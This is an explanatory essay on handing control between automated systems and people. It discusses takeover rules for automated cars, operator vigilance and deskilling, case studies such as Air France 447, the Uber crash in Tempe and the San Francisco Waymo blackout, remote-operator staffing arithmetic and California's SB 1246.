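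Regulation 157 guards against this in several ways. The car must show when the system is active and must at least display a message when the system refuses to start. Switching the system off by button must take more than a single brief touch, for example a double press, and the car must ensure that the driver is in control of the steering. During a takeover request, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of the eyes, as well as holding the wheel, unless the driver clearly overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating.

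The car is also not allowed to switch automatically from automated lane keeping to a lesser function that continuously steers or controls its speed. This prevents an especially dangerous kind of mode confusion. After a drop from Level 3 to Level 2, the car would feel much the same to the driver because it would still be steering. If the driver believed the system was still responsible for watching the road, nobody would be watching it.

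A second problem is that control can switch back and forth between the car and the driver when the confidence score is close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, the car checks the score once a second, and each reading is equally likely to be 0.89 or 0.91. Two readings in a row would differ half the time, so if control followed the score, it would switch about 30 times a minute.

Engineers solve this with two thresholds, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 °C and off at 20 °C. The gap between them is called hysteresis. With a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂, the rule for a score c is:

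- if the car is driving and c < τ₁, request a takeover
- if the person is driving and c > τ₂, offer to drive again
- otherwise, change nothing

With thresholds of 0.90 for requesting a takeover and 0.97 for offering to take control back, a score that wavers between 0.89 and 0.91 causes one request and no offer. The gap should be wider than the score's ordinary fluctuations. Designers can also require the score to stay above the upper threshold for a period such as 30 seconds, because a brief recovery may only mean that the camera had a clear view between two lorries. The drawback is that people sometimes keep driving when the system could have managed.

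Regulation 157 also prevents rapid switching. A takeover request continues until the driver takes over or the minimum-risk manoeuvre begins, even if the score recovers after five seconds. Either the driver or the system can start the change to manual driving, but the system can become active again only if the driver deliberately reactivates it and it passes its own checks. After a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the driver must also restart the engine.

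Even with these rules, there needs to be a gap between the conditions for switching the system on and those for keeping it on, because the regulation uses the same list for both. If the weather is barely good enough, a driver could switch the system on, receive a takeover request a minute later and repeat this after the next bend. Each takeover would add a few seconds in which the driver was not yet ready to drive.

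A gap between the confidence thresholds for handing over and resuming control does not help if the score recovers for the wrong reason, for example because strange smoke changes shape and the model mistakes it for fog. If the car needs the driver's consent to resume driving, a driver who can see a fire engine in the smoke can refuse. Drivers seldom have to make this decision in seconds, as they do when taking over.

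## Whether the person is ready to take over

How well a person takes over often depends on how they spent the hours or years before the request. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a classic paper, describes this problem in industrial process control. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the ones they cannot work out how to automate, which often means handling abnormal conditions. This takes more skill than usual, but the operator gets less practice because the machine now does the routine work. After years of watching a machine, even an experienced operator may have lost the skill needed to take over.

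Suppose an operator used to decide 100 cases a day. At 90% coverage, the operator gets the ten that are hardest for the model. If a better model raises coverage to 99.9%, the operator gets one case every ten days, and it is probably harder still. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. She also reports a concern that the first automated plants relied on skills operators had acquired before automation, which later generations would lack.

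The argument applies more to some handovers than to others. A radiologist who gets a third of all mammograms still reads thousands a year, while a driver who gets one takeover request a month hardly practises. The argument also combines several problems that have different remedies: people stop paying attention, lose track of the situation, trust the machine too much, or lose their skills.

### Lapses of vigilance

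In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps. About 12 times every half hour, it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. Their detection rate fell by about 10 to 15 percentage points after the first half hour, then declined more slowly.

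Bainbridge cites this research for her claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Her description of monitoring for unlikely abnormalities as "humanly impossible" is too strong, because Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of the double jumps. But they had one to catch every two or three minutes, while the supervisor of a reliable AI system may wait months for an abnormality.

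Her solution is an automatic alarm, which is essentially a takeover request. A person who can rely on the alarm does not have to watch. She then asks who will notice if the alarm stops working. Operators do not check a system closely after it has run well for a long time, so a silent failure is especially hard to catch. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

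### Losing track of the situation

A person can also be awake and attentive but not know what is going on. They then lack situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. Bainbridge describes how operators who controlled a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act sooner than that can use only the little information they have already taken in.

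In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped people make decisions. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out what to do to passively following what the machine did.

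Giving people something to decide may help more than showing them more information. A driver who chooses when to overtake has a reason to know where the other cars are. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a driving-simulator study, found that most drivers responded to hazards proactively when driving manually, but made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when partial automation was driving.

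### Trusting the machine too much

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers on a Swedish test track. The most striking result comes from 76 of these drivers, whom *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) covers in more detail. Each driver spent 30 minutes supervising a Volvo that followed another car and seemed to drive itself almost perfectly. A safety driver in the back seat was actually in control. The car in front then suddenly changed lanes, revealing either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

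Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. All 76 had been told that the system had limits and that they had to intervene, for example when there was an object in the lane. Sixty had been told this in classroom training. Reminders during the drive had kept the drivers' eyes on the road.

Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often (9 of 30) as those who did not have to (12 of 46). The car was hit by 8 of the 30 drivers who faced it, and the rubbish bag by 13 of the 46 who faced that. These shares are almost the same, which suggests that the crashes were not just decisions to run over a bag. None of the drivers who crashed braked, and about half never started to steer.

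The two groups differed in how much they trusted the automation. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust that it would handle the situation, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Nearly all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Drivers gave their trust ratings after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers. The inflatable car and empty track may also have made some of them less worried than they would have been on a road. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a person can see a hazard and not realise that they need to act.

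High trust can develop quickly. *Do you trust me?* reports that after a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when their car made an evasive manoeuvre around a sudden hazard. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, but not intervening may have been sensible if the car was already avoiding the hazard.

A later set of experiments gives the best evidence for handover on request. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) reports that no driver crashed when an automated car issued a takeover request before the same kind of event. The request made it clear that the driver was now responsible. Drivers still looked at the road less than usual for up to 15 seconds afterwards, partly because they were looking at the instrument display, so the request has to come early.

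Together, the two results suggest that over-trust is dangerous mainly when the machine gives no signal. Drivers who were not supervising at all responded safely after a timely request to take over, but more than a quarter of those who were supervising crashed when they received no request. The second result more closely resembles a silent failure.

### Loss of skill

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight such growths. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three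 months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

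The clear drop was in adenomas of any kind. The doctors did not find fewer of the more dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas averaged 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These counts are too small to rule out a difference.

The study was observational, so the software may not have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have been more rushed or tired, because the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The review *Augmentation or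 erosion?* adds seasonal variation and changes over time as possible explanations.

Two further details support these objections. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with the software, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*, although earlier randomised trials had found that such software raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. If the rate with the software was below the old rate without it, something else may have lowered detection in both groups. The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher rates. That could be regression to the mean, because a centre with an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three even if nothing else changes.

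A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

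The trials may not contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with the software and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may be temporary. A habit of relying on the software, such as searching the screen less widely, could develop in three months and then disappear, but a doctor with 27 years' experience would probably not lose the underlying skill so fast. This is only partly reassuring for handover, because a person who receives the machine's hard cases is like the Polish doctors, working with the machine one moment and without it the next.

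### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was flying at 35,000 feet. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. This was close to a confidence-triggered handover, because the computers detected that the data were unreliable and gave control to the pilots.

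The takeover time was excellent, with one of the two co-pilots announcing within a couple of seconds that he had control. But he then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but the pilots never identified the stall or made the correct response, which is to lower the nose. The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

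The warning system also misled the crew. The designers had not expected anyone to fly so slowly, so when the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected true readings of the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid. The stall warning then stopped even though the stall was worse. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose, the computers accepted the readings again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm.

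The crew in this accident lost situation awareness and also lacked skill. The BEA found that the co-pilots had no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The crew noticed the disconnection at once, so vigilance was not the main problem. The fault had also happened before, and other crews who lost their airspeed readings to ice in cruise had kept control.

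### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), published in 2019, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records:

| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
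| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, but delayed braking for a second |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not provided for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking.

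The operator in the driver's seat of the Uber test car was there to take over. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that she had been watching television on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

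The operator's lapse of vigilance was extreme, since they had turned their attention to a screen. Over-trust probably made the phone seem safe to use. The software changed its classification of the pedestrian but did not ask the operator to take over. At about 44 mph (20 metres a second), a request at the first change of category, 5.2 seconds before impact, would have left about 50 metres after an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. Hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped the car in about 28 metres. A trigger based on changes of category might have saved the pedestrian, but it would also have produced many needless requests, because software often changes its classification of distant objects.

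### Whether people do better on unprecedented events

The usual reason for handing strange events to people is that people can reason about things they have never seen. Supporters of this view often cite two flights as proof.

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese less than two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and its engines lost almost all thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger judged that he could not reach a runway and landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the strike. All 155 people on board survived.

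On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart soon after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through wiring, fuel and hydraulic systems, and the aircraft's computers produced a long series of fault messages. No checklist covered that combination of failures. The crew landed safely with 469 people on board.

| | Air France 447 | US Airways 1549 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
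| Time from failure to landing or impact | Under 4.5 minutes | About 3.5 minutes | Nearly 2 hours |
| Practice | No training in manual flying at high altitude | Long experience, but no simulator training for this event | Long experience, with five pilots in the cockpit |
| Understanding of the aircraft's condition | Never identified the stall | Knew almost at once that the engines had failed | Worked it out gradually |

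Time helped the Qantas crew a great deal. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2013 report, they needed about 50 minutes to work through the initial procedures, which they could take because the damaged aircraft was still flyable. They also tested its handling before trying to land. But time does not explain the difference between the other two flights, since the Air France crew had almost a minute more than Sullenberger.

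Practice mattered, although nobody had practised these exact events. The NTSB's 2010 report on Flight 1549 notes that the airline trained pilots for the loss of both engines only at high altitude, where there is time to restart them. The checklist was also written for high altitude, and the crew finished only part of it. They could rely on well-practised parts of the task: flying by hand, choosing a gliding speed and dividing the work between two people.

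The clearest difference is that the successful crews had a working mental model of the aircraft. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist told him to. This kept power on for the computers that prevent an A320 from stalling. The Qantas captain, Richard de Crespigny, later wrote that he stopped trying to follow everything that had failed and asked what still worked. The Air France pilots did not understand what their aircraft was doing, even though it was undamaged and its engines were working.

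Three flights cannot show that people generally do better than machines on unprecedented events. People remember the two successes because they were remarkable, and nobody knows how an automatic system would have handled those flights. The engine failures were obvious in both, so neither crew had to discover that an AI system had misjudged the situation, as a crew would after a silent failure. Both landings also depended partly on automation that still worked, and the NTSB credited the survival of everyone on Flight 1549 partly to luck, including having boats nearby.

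The cases support the narrower claim that people can handle an event they were not trained for if they recognise what has gone wrong, can respond using skills they use regularly, and have enough time to do so. Handing control to someone who has been reading a message does not by itself provide any of these conditions.

### What helps

**Manual practice** is the oldest remedy. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift or, if that was impractical, practise in a simulator. Airlines encourage pilots to hand-fly occasionally for the same reason (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' control of the aircraft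 was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that pilots should practise working out what is happening as well as flying by hand.

Drills with rare failures work better if people do not know what is coming. In a simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that pilots handled emergencies well when these were presented as in their regular training, but much less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) later compared pilots trained with varied and unpredictable problems to pilots trained with the same problems in a predictable form. The first group did better in a subsequent surprise test. Each group had only about ten pilots, but the result fits Bainbridge's argument that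 training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

An operator of an AI system could similarly add old cases with known answers to the queue of requests. Airport security does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Bainbridge warns against making the machine itself fail more often as an exercise, because people will stop trusting it. Telling people immediately afterwards that a case was a test avoids most of that problem.

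**Driver monitoring** can detect some people who are not ready. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would probably have detected that the Uber operator was not ready. It would have been less useful for the Volvo drivers, who were looking straight at the object. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) analysed 54 of these drivers and found three patterns in their earlier behaviour that were associated with crashing: looking at the road too little, staring at its centre too much, and responding slowly to reminders. About 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road too little. The researchers already knew which drivers had crashed when they found these patterns, so the method still needs to be tested on new drivers.

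Another option is to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and a monitoring system hands control to the automation only when the person is distracted. A group including de Winter of Delft University of Technology studied this with 91 people in a driving simulator. The arrangement keeps the driver in practice and aware of the road, but it gives up most of the convenience that people buy automation for. It would also be no use for a task such as screening, which is automated to save people's time.

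### Who has to be ready, and who is blamed

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

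These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but an amending law postponed it, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own safety rules.

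Awareness is a modest demand, and the Volvo experiment suggests it will not be enough. Those drivers knew the system's limits because the researchers had just explained them, and 28% still crashed. A provider could meet a weak reading of Article 14 with a warning in the manual, without making anyone safer. Testing whether people catch the system's errors would give much better evidence of effective oversight.

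The person who fails to catch an error may also take the blame for it. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the human in an automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, which protects the technology and its makers.

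The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this description fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly at fault, because she had been watching a screen when her job was to watch the road. But Uber had designed the software, removed the second operator and failed to check whether the remaining one was paying attention.

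Blaming a driver is harder to defend when no driver could have done better. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people drove a simulated car whose automation reached its limit in a bend, and none stayed in their lane. The researchers concluded that courts should reconsider what they expect of drivers in such cars. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that anyone assigning blame should consider what the driver was able to do, because long periods of supervision make it harder to take back control quickly.

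Confidence-triggered handover could make this problem worse, because even a request that came too late will appear in the system's log as a call for help. To judge the person fairly, investigators would also need to know when the system could first have detected that something was wrong, what it showed the person, and how long people in tests took to respond to the same request.

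## Remote operators and many requests at once

A driver in an automated car gets one takeover request at a time, but remote operators share the requests from a whole fleet of driverless cars. A request they normally answer within seconds may wait much longer when many cars send one at once. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across about a third of the city.

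### Advice and control from a distance

In remote assistance, a person sends a vehicle information or advice while its software keeps driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the job at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, to that of a dispatcher advising a human driver. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes from somewhere else. A slow connection is much more dangerous in this case because the operator is reacting to an out-of-date picture of the road. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels 4 metres in that time.

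In February 2026, Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. In its reply of 17 February, Waymo described only remote assistance. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once.

Waymo's agents answer requests but do not watch the cars. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and an available agent answers it and returns to the pool. The exchange takes seconds on average. Some requests are about whether a car is clean, and others are for a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the advice, and Waymo says that cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. It also says that a car may send a request "even if the ADS [automated driving system]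 can confidently proceed," so low confidence is not the only trigger.

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph and fixed steering angles to get it out of a lane on a fast road. According to the letter, nobody had used it outside training.

The car can reject bad advice, but this safeguard does not always work. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

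Tesla allows its operators to do more. In its reply of 26 March, the company says that they can give advice, change a car's path, and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves at up to 10 mph, but they can take control only when the car is stationary or nearly so. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

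### Five collisions under remote control

UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* lists five collisions that happened after a remote operator took over a Tesla robotaxi. The list comes from the news site Electrek, which analyzed reports that Tesla filed with NHTSA.

| Date and place | Why or where the operator took over | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move on, and the person supervising it on board could not make it do so | A metal fence, at 8 mph, after mounting the kerb |
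| January 2026, Austin | The car needed help with navigation | A construction barrier, at 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car was stuck in a dead-end street | A tree stump |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV, at about 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The car was in an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster, at about 1 mph |

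All of these were minor. The Houston car damaged only a bumper, according to Electrek (2026), but Tesla had just three cars in the city at the time and had been running there for about a month. Electrek takes this as a sign of how often the cars need rescuing.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Tesla does not publish how often its operators take control, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the five collisions came from 50 takeovers or 50,000. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Operators also take over in the tightest spots, where a driver on board might have scraped the dumpster too. The collisions do show that a remote operator can make matters worse, even at walking pace and with plenty of time.

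### The San Francisco blackout

The blackout of 20 December began with a fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E and affected 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then crosses in turn. At some dark signals, the car also sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice before it goes.

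Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement from three days later, explains that the cars sent a sudden spike of these requests because signals were dark across so much of the city. The requests backed up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Some stood in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved around them. That evening Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

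Waymo's statement emphasises that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. City officials emphasise the cars that did not. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were out of action for two minutes or longer. Both figures can be right, and together they suggest about one long stop for every five successful crossings. (Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city in the hundreds, so the 1,500 may include cars that stalled more than once.)

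The consequences came out at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded, which Waymo blamed on the same surge of requests. Dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor reached a Waymo executive almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but calls from the mayor are not a practical way to get every stalled car moved.

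Waymo had given a milder account in January. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative told state regulators of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. A 40-minute wait for an ambulance can matter more than hundreds of two-minute stops, though three may count as a small number. Waymo apologised for the disruption in March but still declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many operators it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity.

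### What failed

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the software in Waymo's cars did not appear to have failed. He called what happened during the blackout an "operational management failure", because the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

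Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, considered several explanations before Waymo published its own. The power failure might have cut the wireless connection between cars and staff, the cars might have rejected every suggestion the staff made, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once they outnumbered the staff. Smith warns that a poorly managed queue can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car's request as a separate problem.

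Waymo's statement supports the view that there were too many requests, and it mentions slow replies, not a lost connection. It does not show whether staff handled the requests in a sensible order. Waymo later told the supervisors that it had introduced a form of triage, which suggests that the order could have been improved.

Missy Cummings directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised NHTSA. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she argues that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both want extra permit conditions for companies whose fleets exceed a certain size. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, when thousands of stalled cars could block the roads that rescuers need.

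During the blackout, the cars detected that something was unusual and asked for help, as their designers intended, so the failure was not silent. It was not a black swan either, because the software already had a rule for dark signals, and Smith calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". A handover triggered by low confidence can therefore fail even when every car asks for help at the right moment.

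### Why staffing for an average day fails

Companies can share operators among cars because cars usually need help at different times. A rare event removes this advantage by making many cars unsure at the same time. A hypothetical fleet of 800 cars shows how large the effect can be.

On a normal day, each car sends one request every two hours, and an operator takes 30 seconds to answer it. The fleet therefore sends

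800 / 2 = 400 requests an hour

which take 400 × 30 = 12,000 seconds to answer. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the average number of busy operators is

12,000 / 3,600 ≈ 3.3

Requests do not arrive evenly, so the company keeps ten operators on duty at a time. If the requests are independent, the number open at any moment roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many unrelated events coincide by chance. Ten operators would then seem more than enough, because more than ten requests would be open for only about one minute a day in total.

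Then the power fails, and each moving car sends four requests an hour. A car that is waiting for an answer stands still and sends no further requests. The fleet then changes as follows:

1. At first all 800 cars are moving, so they send 800 × 4 = 3,200 requests an hour.
2. Each operator can answer 120 requests an hour, so the ten of them can answer 1,200.
3. The backlog at first grows at a rate of 2,000 an hour, and every request in it belongs to a standing car. As more cars stand still, fewer are left to send new requests.
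4. The backlog stops growing when new requests match answers. If M cars are moving, this happens when 4M = 1,200, so M = 300.
5. The other 500 cars are standing. At 1,200 answers an hour, a car that joins the back of the queue waits 500 / 1,200 of an hour, or 25 minutes.

Each car now drives for 15 minutes on average and then waits for 25. The fleet also gets into this state quickly. The number of standing cars after t hours is approximately

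500 × (1 − e^(−4t))

which gives 250 cars after about ten minutes and about 490 after an hour. A manager who took ten minutes to understand the problem would already have half of the eventual standstill on the streets.

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Cars standing | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 25 minutes |
| 20 operators instead of ten | 200 | 5 minutes |
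| Two requests an hour from each moving car instead of four | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 60 seconds for each answer instead of 30 | 650 | 65 minutes |

The last row shows a realistic danger, because unfamiliar scenes take longer to judge. The example also leaves out cars blocking other cars, which would make the standstill worse. On the other hand, it assumes that no car resolves the uncertainty on its own while it waits, and Waymo says its cars usually do. The numbers are therefore not an estimate of what happened in San Francisco.

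Large fleets can be more vulnerable than small ones. If requests are independent, a company might staff for the average plus three standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its average. This gives 9 operators for 800 cars and 51 for 8,000. In the outage, however, the small fleet would need at least 27 operators and the large one 267. The small fleet would have a third of the staff it needed, and the large one less than a fifth. This is a good argument for Koopman and Cummings' proposal to add permit conditions as fleets grow.

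A company can reduce the risk by spreading its cars over several cities, because operators elsewhere can help in a local blackout. Waymo's agents already work as a shared pool. But a faulty software update or a failed data centre could affect every city at once. Outside transport, a hospital group that uses one model to read its scans could have the same problem. A change in the scanners' software could lower the model's confidence at every site on the same morning, and every site would need the same few radiologists.

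### California's answer

The most direct remedy is to have enough operators for the busiest hour. California took a step in this direction on 30 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1246, an autonomous vehicle law that takes effect on 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the final text.

The law requires companies to have enough remote operators on duty to respond immediately to every request for support. The only exception is a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control that affects the car's connection. A power cut that left the mobile network working would therefore not qualify. In the example, the company would need at least 27 operators in an outage, although only three or four would be busy on a normal day.

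Companies must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. Each company works out this number from its own hazard analysis, so the result depends on which events it considers. A company that treated requests as independent would conclude that ten sessions were almost always enough, while one that included a blackout would conclude that it needed capacity for at least 27.

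When a failure in a shared system immobilises much of a fleet, the company must immediately tell the local authorities where the affected cars are and must, where appropriate, send technicians to cars it cannot recover remotely. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. The staffing rule carries no such fine, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles may not renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies with the rule.

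The law leaves open two of the gaps that Markey's office complained about. Companies must report how fast their technicians arrive and how they handle fleetwide failures, and the department will publish summaries for each company. But the law does not require them to report how often cars send requests for remote assistance in ordinary service. It requires remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States, so Waymo could keep its agents in the Philippines.

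### Rationing an operator's attention

Employing 27 people for work that usually needs three or four is expensive, and many fields do not have enough experts to hire. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a system more selective about requesting help when operators are busy.

One method limits how many requests the system can make. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition for software agents that help run an electricity grid. When power lines risk overloading, an agent proposes remedies, such as redirecting the flow. If it has low confidence in them, it can send the human operator an alarm ahead of time. Each alarm uses part of a budget that represents the operator's attention. The competition tested how well agents ran the network and whether their alarms were relevant.

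A budget for alarms corrects a fault in a fixed threshold, which doesn't penalize the system for needless requests. The result was visible in Claude Code, where people refused fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many approval prompts. An agent with a budget has a reason to save its alarms for serious trouble, and an early alarm gives the operator time to study the grid before anything fails.

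In an emergency, however, an agent can run out of its alarm budget. Suppose it may send three alarms in a shift and uses two on a hot afternoon. If a storm then threatens lines in four regions, it can warn the operator about only one. All four alarms would be justified, and the operator would probably want to receive them. A designer could allow the agent to exceed its budget in an emergency, but the agent would have to recognise the emergency.

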